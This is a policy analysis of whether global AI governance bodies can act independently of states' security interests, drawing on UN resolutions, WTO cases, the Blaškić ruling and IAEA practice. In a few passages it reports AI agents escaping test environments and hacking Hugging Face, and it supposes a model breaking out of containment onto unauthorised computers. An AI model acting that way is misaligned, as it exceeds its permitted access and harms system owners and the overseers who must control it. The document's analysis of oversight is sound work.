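# Can a global AI governance body be independent of its members' national security interests?

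## What independence means and which international AI bodies exist

An international AI governance body is an organisation through which states assess AI, negotiate about it, agree technical standards for it or check what other states do with it. Governments have set up several since 2024. Over the same period, their armed forces and intelligence agencies have also been adopting AI, largely out of public view. This raises the question of whether such a body can work independently of its members' security interests.

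A global AI governance body might want to know which AI systems the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses, and for what. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, makes and breaks codes, and protects US government systems. US law makes most of that work secret, and an employee who answered the body in full would risk prison. The NSA's counterparts in China and Russia would not tell the body any more. It could publish the refusals, but it could not tell from them whether the agencies had much to hide.

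The NSA may see the newest commercial models before the public does. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that allows developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the scheme is voluntary, that the NSA is one of three lead agencies, and that the process for deciding which models count as "covered" is classified. An international body that asked for the list of covered models would therefore be asking for secret information.

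### Secret agencies and a shared technology

An intelligence agency finds out what other governments and armed groups want to hide, and reports it to its own government. It intercepts messages, recruits informants, studies satellite images and breaks into computers. Many agencies also defend their own government's networks, and some carry out sabotage. AI is useful at nearly every step, from translating and sorting intercepted messages to finding software flaws that let an intruder in.

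Classification is the legal system by which a government marks information as secret and punishes people who pass it on. The US has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage disclosure would do. To read a classified document, a person needs a job-related reason and a security clearance, which the government grants after a background check. Agencies are especially careful to protect their "sources and methods", the people, devices and techniques they use to obtain intelligence, so even a mundane fact can stay secret for decades because it would show how the agency learned it.

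A state can classify a programme's existence as well as its contents, so an international body may get the same answer from an agency with nothing to declare and an agency with a great deal to declare. States also issue the security clearances. If the body's staff need a US clearance to read a US file, the US government decides which of them may know what it contains.

Secret and public work on AI are hard to separate because the technology is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military ends. Large AI models are dual-use in an unusually direct way because training gives them a general ability to read, write and program. The trained model is a file of numbers, and examining it does not show whether it will be put to civilian or military use. A hospital can use the file to summarise patient records and repair its scheduling software. A cyber command, the military unit that attacks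 and defends computer networks, can take the same file, train it further on its own data, connect it to hacking tools and set it to look for a way into a foreign power grid.

Commercial AI systems have already done the kind of hacking a cyber command does. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Governments also want to use commercial models for security work on their own terms. In June 2026, as Tanner and colleagues note, Trump ordered an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A useful definition of military AI therefore has to cover any AI, including commercial models, that people develop, adapt or use for armed forces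 or intelligence agencies.

### Three kinds of independence

Calling a body independent can mean any of three things. Institutional independence means no single member can control the body through appointments, money or dismissal. Informational independence means the body can get the information it needs without the permission of the state concerned. Practical independence means the body can publish findings and act on them against the wishes of a powerful member.

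A body can have one kind of independence and lack another. The UN's scientific panel on AI has a good deal of institutional independence, since no UN office reviews or approves its findings. But it has no informational independence from intelligence agencies, because it works from existing research.

Official claims of independence tend to concern institutional independence, which is the easiest kind to write into a statute. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel says it will stay independent because members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. These are sensible safeguards against a member who works for someone else, but they do not give the panel access to documents that a government wants to withhold.

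How much that matters depends on what the body is for.

### What each kind of body needs to know

A scientific panel reads and weighs research. The UN panel's first report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, put the US share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and China's at 15%, and found that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months. Experts can do such work without any government's permission, but they cannot do it for an undisclosed capability, which is something a state can do with AI but has not made public, whether through a secret model, adaptation or use. The panel's figures omit any supercomputer or model that appears in no publication, and the panel cannot estimate how much is missing.

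A forum for talks depends on governments saying what they want and what they would accept, which they do voluntarily. Secrecy therefore harms it less, although delegates may end up negotiating over AI systems whose real abilities only some of them know.

A standards organisation has to settle how to choose a test, how to compare two results, and how hard to push a model to bring out what it can do (called "capability elicitation"). It can do all of this without seeing a result from a secret system. Each intelligence agency decides whether to apply the standard to its own models.

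An inspectorate verifies whether states keep an agreement, which means checking evidence rather than trusting them. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear activities. An AI inspectorate would have to establish which data centres a state has, what runs on them and whether the state's own declaration is complete. It could not rely on published research, as a panel can, because a state that breaches an agreement does not publish the breach. Without informational independence, an inspectorate may certify a state that is cheating, whereas a panel would produce an incomplete report and could say so.

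### What exists at the end of 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, appointed by the UN General Assembly, and its mandate is limited to the non-military domain. It issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). It also writes shorter briefs, including one in September on the Hugging Face break-in. That incident was already public by then, but if the agents involved had belonged to an intelligence service, the panel would probably have had nothing to write about.

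The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the UN's forum for talks, open to all 193 member states and to companies, researchers and civil society. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, in the same resolution as the panel, and gave it no power to regulate or enforce. The first session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part only at working level, through a senior adviser from the White House science office who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues report that the six months of consultation beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning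 help for countries to develop their own skills, infrastructure and institutions, while most other groups ranked safety first.

The co-chairs released an 18-page summary on 8 September, which closed the first cycle, as the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) recounts. They saw four areas of emerging agreement, set out in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

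- AI holds promise for development, provided that states weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- Governing AI is beyond any one government, company or institution, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet because every state belongs to it.

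The four do not include inspection or state secrets. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the co-chairs as recording that views still differ over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which bears on whether to build anything stronger than a forum. The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must hold consultations in which governments agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The General Assembly has not yet mandated a third session.

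China's World AI Cooperation Organization is also described as independent in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence ...* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. By November it had 38 founding members, China had become the first of them to approve the agreement, and the organization was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

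The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government AI institutes from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK also became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Of the four kinds of body, it is closest to a standards organisation. Its members have completed a first guidance document on how outside evaluators should test models, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

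The network's strengths and weaknesses are nearly the reverse of the UN panel's. Some of its institutes can look at models before release. The US institute, for example, has agreements to do so with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But each institute belongs to a government. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the US institute, announced that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

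No international inspectorate for AI exists. The UN panel and the Dialogue have no power to set or enforce rules, the network of institutes exchanges methods, and China presents its organisation as a way to build practical partnerships and capacity. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA has been proposed but not created. Talks on military AI run separately, and *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that UN member states held their first exchange devoted to the subject in Geneva in June 2026. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) judges that many of the conversations on AI and security are still exploratory, with states agreeing on terms and listing concerns.

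### Is independence possible, and is it necessary?

Some hold that a governance body cannot be independent where national security is at stake. It can learn of a secret programme from the state that runs it, but that state can refuse to share information. It can also learn of one from a rival state's spies, but the rival has its own interests, or from a leak, but it cannot rely on leaks. If the body presses too hard for information, the member whose programme matters most may leave.

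Governments' public statements fit this view. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a UN meeting in September 2025 that the United States rejects "centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He repeated the position at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026) and at the UN Security Council that September. At the same Council meeting, Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls on AI, and that dialogue must be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to the Chinese-language news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). If a body's findings required consensus, any member could veto them and the body would have no practical independence.

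Still, these statements suggest only that governments are unwilling, not that independence is impossible. States with much to hide have let IAEA inspectors into civilian nuclear plants. Even in the week of that Council meeting, there was a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation considers a development to watch.

Others answer that a civilian-only body does not need independence from security interests, because its work does not involve them. A ministry that wants advice on data centres, teacher training or chatbots for children loses nothing if the NSA's models stay secret. Keeping to a narrow task can also protect a body. The co-chairs of the UN panel declined to make policy recommendations with their first report, saying this would politicise the panel's work as a source of evidence. By the same reasoning, a panel that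 demanded military secrets would soon antagonise some of the governments it serves.

The weak point in this argument is dual use. Intelligence agencies also have the technology that a civilian body would assess, perhaps in better versions. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council that the three major threats are catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. A secret government programme could contribute to any of them. The wording of the body's findings therefore matters a good deal, because a civilian panel can defend the claim that no published system can do something, but not the claim that no system can.

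A third group thinks that rules and technology can secure part of the independence that is politically out of reach. At the same Council meeting, Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. According to AISI, the Canadian institute in the international network has argued for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators state openly what they tested and how, but withhold details that would help an attacker, such as test questions about biological weapons. This somewhat weakens the excuse that evaluators can't publish anything unless they publish everything.

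This is the most promising of the three positions, though so far it rests on cooperation. Selective disclosure lets an evaluator withhold some of the results it has, but the evaluator has no results if an intelligence agency never lets it in. Incident-reporting schemes have the same gap because they capture only the incidents that somebody reports. Good drafting can give a body most of its institutional independence, but informational independence requires rights of access, or means of detection that work without the state's consent, and no AI body has either.

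Anyone judging a body's independence, or drafting its rules, can start with the mandate, because a right to enter sites is useless to a body that may not examine military AI or that lets each state define its own national security. The second test is who appoints, pays and can dismiss the body's leaders. The third is what intelligence agencies such as the NSA could be withholding, and whether they would share it. A body that does obtain secrets becomes a target, so the fourth test is whether members can spy on it or through it. The fifth is what inspectors could establish at declared and undeclared sites, and what they would expose in the process. The last is what the body can do when a powerful state refuses to comply.

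## Do the rules cover military AI, and who decides what is national security?

The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue may not work on military AI. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created both bodies. Its opening recital limits their work to "the non-military domain" and excludes AI "for military purposes". The resolution defines neither phrase and does not mention national security or intelligence agencies, so it leaves unclear whether the panel may examine a model that the NSA uses.

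### How a passing reference became a limit

Negotiators built up the clause over several drafts. In the second revision (rev 2) of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments decided to set up the two bodies. A panel working under that text could have written a chapter on AI targeting, and a government that objected would have had to argue from the scope of the Compact, a separate document.

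In rev 3, the United Nations' next draft, negotiators applied the words to the resolution itself, saying that it "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. This left some room to consider military AI where it overlaps with non-military AI. Rev 4, the following draft, removed most of that room by replacing "focuses" with "limited" and applying the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue as well as the resolution. The Assembly adopted that wording almost unchanged.

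The drafts do not show which governments asked for the change. Between rev 2 and rev 3, the negotiators also made it compulsory for candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, so the panel gained some institutional independence while its scope narrowed.

The panel could argue that it may assess military AI, but its case would be weak. The limit is in the preamble, where the Assembly sets out its reasons and assumptions. The numbered paragraphs, which assign the tasks, ask the panel to assess research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI and make no exception for military uses. However, the preamble explicitly applies the limit to the panel's activities, and the Assembly can change the mandate of a panel that stretches it. The Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027 and is the first scheduled chance to amend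 the clause.

### The separate talks on military AI

Eight months before it created the panel, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution limited instead to military AI. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (Resolution 79/239, 2024) covers the whole life cycle of AI "applied in the military domain", from pre-design through testing, sale and use to decommissioning. It created no body, but asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. A separate group of experts discusses those weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention.

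The Secretary-General received 49 submissions, only 31 of them from states, according to Bruun and colleagues. A similar request about autonomous weapons the year before drew responses from 73 states. States listed intelligence gathering and cyber defence among the opportunities, so governments at least acknowledged these uses in general terms.

In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a resolution to hold three days of informal exchanges on the resulting report. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against this one, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The US delegation objected that the text risked leading towards global governance of military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

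The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare reports that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus on any measure, and Russia opposed all binding ones, but most participants wanted more talks. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) reports that delegates were still asking what "AI in the military domain" means and kept military AI largely apart from the wider debate on AI. According to the UN disarmament office, UNODA, the Assembly required only one written product, a factual summary for the disarmament committee.

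UNIDIR, the UN's research institute on disarmament, has gone a little further than the diplomats. It set up a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026 and announced a forum on military AI in October. Its director, Robin Geiss, told reporters that all five major nuclear powers had paid towards the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). That includes the United States, which voted against talks among governments on the same subject and did not attend them. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, and the guidelines UNIDIR is preparing for industry are voluntary.

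### What falls between them

On paper the two resolutions cover all AI, since whatever is not military is civilian. But a single product can have both military and civilian uses, and nobody is responsible for deciding which category it belongs in. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) notes that military systems use models first built for civilian settings. Privacy International also told the Geneva meeting, in its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), that military systems now draw on all kinds of data, well beyond traditional military intelligence.

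Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose model to an intelligence agency, which uses it to search intercepted messages. The panel can read research about the public version, but if the panel asks how the agency uses the model, the government can reply that the purpose is military. In Geneva, the same government can reply that the model is a civilian product and that the agency is not part of the armed forces. Neither resolution defines its boundary, so both replies are arguable, and the government can use them to keep the case out of both forums.

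Treating everything a defence ministry runs as military would not help much. The NSA is part of the US defence department, but the CIA is not. Britain's GCHQ, which does similar work to the NSA, is a civilian agency, as is China's Ministry of State Security, while Russia's GRU is military. The same work on the same model would fall inside or outside the panel's mandate depending on which part of a government ran it.

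Regions also differ on what falls under military AI. Afina notes in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that the 2025 consultation on military AI for Latin America and the Caribbean also covered policing, border security and organised crime because of the region's security situation.

In the talks on autonomous weapons, China, Israel, Russia and the United States want to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons being discussed. Most other states want to drop it, partly because it could exempt weapons that only injure people or damage objects. Bruun and colleagues attribute such seemingly technical disputes to states' vested interests in how much the talks cover. An AI body that leaves "military" undefined can expect the same dispute whenever it asks a question that a member doesn't want to answer.

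### How two European texts treat national security

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a public agency or a private firm. The Act's recitals give separate reasons for exempting defence and national security. The reason for defence is mainly that international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force. The reason for national security is that the EU treaties leave that field to each member state.

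The exemption applies only to systems used exclusively for an excluded purpose, such as national security. According to the recitals, if a company offers a system for both an excluded purpose and a civilian one, the Act covers the system and the company must comply. A supplier therefore cannot exempt a commercial product by selling it to an intelligence agency. The agency may still use that product for national security, and the Act does not govern that use. If an agency's system is later used for ordinary policing, the Act applies from then on.

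EU member states cannot decide alone what counts as national security. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on challenges to British, French and Belgian laws that required telecoms companies to keep customers' data or pass it to security agencies. It held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, and that EU law covers duties placed on private companies. The AI Act's words "regardless of the type of entity" look like an attempt by member states to regain some of the power they lost in that ruling. The same court would decide how far they succeeded.

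The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence from the convention. It also says a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, human rights obligations and democratic institutions. A state can therefore choose whether to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies, but its human rights obligations bind them either way. However, the convention gives no outside body the job of checking whether the state has kept to that understanding.

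The UN's recital is oddly narrow compared with these two texts. It excludes military AI but does not mention national security, which the Europeans thought they had to name. Read literally, it lets the panel study a civilian intelligence agency's AI. This permission is of little use, because the panel works from existing research and secret agencies publish almost none.

### Four ways to write the limit

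A drafter who must accept some limit for national security can choose among four kinds of clause, which differ mainly in who decides what counts as national security.

| Clause | Typical wording | Who decides | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket exclusion | "This agreement does not apply to AI used for military or national security purposes." | In practice, the state that classifies the use | Governments agree to it quickly, and the body avoids quarrels over secrets |
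| Self-judging exception | "No state need disclose information where it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests." | The state, one request at a time | Powerful states can join, and each refusal leaves a record |
| Reviewable exception | "A state may withhold information where disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A tribunal may review that claim." | A tribunal | It deters claims that have little to do with security |
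| Closed-door procedure | "A state that objects to disclosure shall show the information to an examiner in private." | The examiner, within agreed limits | The body can use a fact without publishing the secret behind it |

States have tried all four in other fields, and in each case the record shows what the wording can and cannot do.

### Security exceptions in trade law

Under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on trade in goods, no state has to supply information whose disclosure "it considers contrary to its essential security interests". A state may also take action that it considers necessary to protect those interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or is taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". For some seventy years, governments disagreed about whether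 the words "it considers" left the whole decision to the state.

A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) gave the first ruling on who decides what is national security in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was stopping its goods from crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that it had acted for its security and that the panel therefore could not examine the matter further. The United States, as a third party, supported Russia's view of the panel's powers.

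The panel rejected this. It held that whether an emergency exists is an objective question that a tribunal can decide. The state defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must be at least plausibly related to those interests. The less an emergency resembles armed conflict, the more the state has to explain. Russia won the case because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency.

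The outcome should reassure governments that fear review, since the tribunal claimed the power to judge but still ruled for a state with a real conflict on its border. An AI body could apply only part of the case, however. The tribunal didn't need Russian secrets because the hostilities were public knowledge, whereas an undisclosed capability leaves no such public evidence. The ruling also concerned the exception for actions, while an AI body would mostly face the exception for information, which has no list of circumstances for a tribunal to check.

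The first Trump administration tested the exception much harder in 2018, when it cited national security to put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. It did so although its defence secretary, James Mattis, had written that the military needed about 3% of US production of each metal. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye brought cases, and in December 2022 WTO panels ruled for all four, finding that a global glut of metal was not an emergency in international relations.

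The Biden administration rejected the rulings, maintained that the WTO has no power to review national security decisions, and refused to lift the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments to it. The rulings have therefore never become binding.

In 2018 the United States government claimed a security interest that its own defence ministry hardly shared, which was an early sign of abuse. An AI body could look for the same sign, such as a trade ministry calling a chatbot's test results a security matter. Review can expose such a claim, but it did not make the United States comply. A drafter should therefore check whether the member most likely to invoke the exception can also disable the tribunal.

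### Secrets before criminal courts

Criminal courts have had to go further than trade panels because they need the secret information itself. In 1997 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia subpoenaed Croatia and its defence minister for military documents as it prepared to try Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. Croatia objected that it alone could determine its national security needs.

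On 29 October 1997, the tribunal's appeals judges agreed with Croatia that the tribunal could not subpoena a state or its officials, because it had no means of punishing them. But they ruled that it could issue binding orders to states, and that a state could not refuse one on grounds of national security. They reasoned that a blanket right to withhold documents might defeat the tribunal's purpose. They also required each order to identify specific documents, explain their relevance, avoid being unduly onerous and allow enough time to comply.

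They then described how a court can handle a secret:

1. The state submits the documents to a single judge, and may supply its own translations so that fewer people see them.
2. That judge examines them in private, if necessary with only the state present.
3. The judge returns any irrelevant documents, and no copy enters the court's files.
4. The state may black out parts of the relevant ones, with an affidavit that explains why.
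5. In exceptional cases the state may keep back one or two very sensitive documents of little relevance, if the responsible minister swears to having examined them and summarises their content.

If the state still refused, the tribunal could make a formal finding and report it to the UN Security Council. The procedure was careful, but it depended on Croatia handing over the files, and much of the material remained unavailable during the trial. In March 2000 the court sentenced Blaškić to 45 years. Croatia's government had just changed after the death of President Tuđman, and its archives began to open. In 2004 the appeals judges, with a good deal of new evidence, overturned most of the convictions and cut the sentence to nine years. The earlier secrecy had therefore helped produce a wrong result, which came to light only because a government lost power.

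The states that founded the International Criminal Court in 1998 knew the Blaškić ruling and kept more control for themselves. Article 72 of the court's statute applies when a state believes that disclosure would harm its national security. The state and the court must first look for a solution, such as narrowing the request, finding another source, or agreeing on summaries, redactions or a closed hearing. If that fails, the state gives its reasons for refusing, unless doing so would reveal the secret.

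When the state itself holds the evidence, the judges cannot order it to disclose. They can ask for more consultation, draw an inference in the trial about whether a fact existed, and report a state that is acting in bad faith to the court's member states, or to the Security Council if the Council referred the case. So if the state keeps refusing, the closed-door procedure works much like a self-judging exception, except that the state may face these consequences.

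An AI body would find it hard to decide what should follow when a state refuses an assessment. Judges in a criminal trial can resolve doubt in favour of the accused, but an AI body has no such rule. If it presumes the worst after every refusal, it will cast suspicion on every state with an intelligence service, but if it presumes nothing, states can refuse without consequence. It might do better to record the capability as "not assessed" and name the state that prevented the assessment. This would at least keep readers from mistaking a missing assessment for a clean one.

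### The US exclusion from nuclear inspection

The best-known security exclusion in an inspection system involves the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. Many states have signed an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency's inspectors more information and wider access. The US version, in force since 2009, applies in full except where it would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to locations and information associated with them. The clause does not include the words "it considers", which would expressly leave that judgment to the United States, but it provides for no outside review, and the US government treats the decision as its own.

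This exclusion matters little because the United States is one of the five states that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, so nobody needs the IAEA to find out whether it has any. The United States accepted inspections largely to show other countries that its own industry would carry a similar burden. An exclusion for AI would matter much more, because the states that most want one are those whose secret capabilities other members would most want the governance body to assess.

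States that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons get no comparable exclusion. They may ask for managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits, but the agency must still be able to do its work. A clause in their standard safeguards agreement also lets a state take nuclear material out of inspection for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine reactors, but the state must tell the agency first and agree arrangements with it. These arrangements cover matters such as timing and reporting. The agency neither approves the military activity nor receives classified information about it. Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have opened talks with the agency on using this clause.

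This pattern is useful for AI because the rules could require a state to notify the body that it had put a given model to a classified use, without requiring it to describe the use. Some agencies may not accept even that. The US government already keeps secret the process for deciding which new models its voluntary testing scheme covers.

### Is the exclusion worth its cost?

The argument for leaving military AI out is that a panel with a military mandate might have faced more opposition from governments, or never have existed. Bruun and colleagues record that the Assembly adopted the civilian resolution without a vote, after negotiators had strengthened its exclusion of military AI. The Assembly has split over military texts. Besides the five votes against the Geneva exchanges, the United Nations recorded nine votes in December 2025 against a demand for human control over nuclear command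 systems, including those of four of the five major nuclear powers: France, Russia, Britain and the United States.

This is plausible but does not prove that the limit produced the agreement. A civilian mandate does not guarantee agreement. In November 2026 a UN committee voted on a draft about non-military AI that covered support for the panel and the Dialogue. It passed by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had introduced the draft. The United States thought it favoured particular technologies, the EU thought it pre-empted a separate UN process, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. None of the objections in that account concerned military AI.

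Critics of the exclusion reply that it hides the most secret uses from the panel, and that those may matter most. But the panel has no right of access to classified material, so a wider mandate would not have let it see any. The exclusion does stop the panel from considering public information about military uses. Klare reports that US forces used an AI system called Maven to help pick targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Researchers can publish on Maven, but the panel is not allowed to consider their findings.

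Excluding military AI was probably a reasonable concession to get the panel started. But it is a poor model for an inspectorate, because inspectors would be certifying states based only on what those states chose to call civilian.

### One model under four clauses

A hypothetical case shows the differences. A company trains a model and sells it to hospitals, which use it to schedule staff and maintain their software. An intelligence agency trains a copy further to find flaws in other people's systems and runs it on a classified network. During a test, the agency's copy breaks out of its closed environment and reaches computers it had no permission to use. The cause is a fault in the original training, so the hospitals' copy has it too. An international body then asks the state to report every serious incident involving the model.

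Under a blanket exclusion, the body hears only about the hospitals. The request does not reach the agency, so the state does not have to refuse it, and no record shows that anything is missing. If the drafters followed the EU's wording, the company is still responsible for the version it sells, because it did not supply the model exclusively for national security, but it cannot fix a fault that the agency has not told it about.

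Under a self-judging exception, the state must respond, but it can decline to report on the agency. The body can then publish the refusal, with the date and the name of the model. A single refusal after years of cooperation would be revealing, so a careful government would refuse all such questions from the start. It could also withhold the hospitals' reports if they showed early signs of the same fault, and nobody could overrule that decision.

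If the exception were reviewable, the state would probably lose on the hospitals, because it would struggle to connect staff schedules with its essential security. It would probably win on the agency, as Russia won on its border. But the part that matters to the hospitals, a fault in a commercial product, is barely secret. A tribunal that can only uphold or reject the refusal cannot separate that fault from the operation around it.

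The closed-door procedure can separate the safety warning from the secret details. An examiner reads the agency's report in private and agrees with the state on a summary stating that this version of the model can leave a closed environment under certain conditions. The summary omits the agency, target and technique, so the body can warn the hospitals without disclosing them. The state must still admit the incident to at least one outsider, and a rival that sees the warning may guess where it came from. The procedure also works only if the agency submits the report, and an examiner cannot tell whether the agency has withheld another one.

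A drafter would do well to combine these clauses. A self-judging exception can protect the content of operations, as long as the state must give notice whenever it invokes the exception. A tribunal can review claims about commercial deployments, and faults common to both copies can go to the examiner. If governments will accept only one improvement, it should be to exclude only the classified use and keep the model itself within the body's mandate, so that a company cannot put a product beyond the body's reach by selling a copy to a spy agency.

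## Who appoints, pays and can remove the body's leaders?

A body with a broad mandate can still serve one member if that member controls the people who run it. Governments can exert influence by proposing candidates, voting on them, withholding money, lending staff, hosting the headquarters, refusing to renew a mandate, or dismissing the person in charge. Blocking one of these routes leaves the others open, so anyone judging a body's institutional independence has to check them all.

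### How the UN chose its panel

An open call for the UN panel's 40 seats drew more than 2,600 candidates. Newsday reports that three UN bodies screened them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres called this review independent. No single government ran it, though member states elect the heads of UNESCO and the Telecommunication Union.

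Guterres then recommended 40 names. The UN General Assembly had told him to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, but he did not have to accept any. It had also ruled out UN employees and allowed at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation. That limit keeps a large country from filling the panel with its own researchers, though a group of allied states could still place one or two each.

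The Assembly voted on the whole list on 12 February 2026. According to the UN, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US delegate, who had asked for the recorded vote, objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. Newsday reports that she also complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen it. The list included two Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado professor. The Assembly approved the list despite US opposition, which is decent evidence that no single state controls appointments to the panel.

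Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and warned of a possible conflict of interest. Because the vote covered all 40 names together, Ukraine could not oppose him without opposing everyone else. But a single list also prevents governments from rejecting individual scientists whose views they dislike. A drafter could keep the single list and have an ethics officer examine challenges to particular candidates before the vote.

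The panel's disclosure rule would not have settled Ukraine's complaint. Members must keep their declarations of interests up to date, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish them or specify which conflicts disqualify a candidate and who decides. A scientist who advises an intelligence agency on a classified project may break the law by naming it, so the form should include questions candidates can lawfully answer, such as whether they hold a security clearance or owe any government a duty of secrecy.

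Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed a stricter rule for the main expert committee, excluding anyone whom a government or company currently employs or pays substantial consulting fees. Read literally, this would also exclude professors in countries where university staff are civil servants. Under the same proposal, a council of 40 states would approve the experts and the annual report, and could change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote, so 27 governments could overrule the scientists. Morse and colleagues expected governments to take more notice of a report they had approved themselves. The UN instead chose looser rules on who may join the panel and does not require governments to approve its findings.

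A government can put pressure on a citizen who serves as an expert in a personal capacity rather than as its representative. In 1985 a UN human rights body asked one of its members, Dumitru Mazilu of Romania, to write a report on human rights and young people. Romania stopped him from travelling to Geneva and told the UN that he was ill. In December 1989 the International Court of Justice advised that a UN treaty on immunities protected him even against his own country, but by then he had missed more than two years of meetings. Publishing a panel's attendance records would make such pressure easier to notice.

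### Who pays, and who lends the staff

The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", which means from the UN budget. The United States is the largest contributor to that budget, with an assessed share of 22%. A government that stops paying loses its Assembly vote only when it owes two full years of dues. Withholding money from the whole UN would be a blunt way to punish one panel, but a staff shortage can weaken the panel even if no one intends that.

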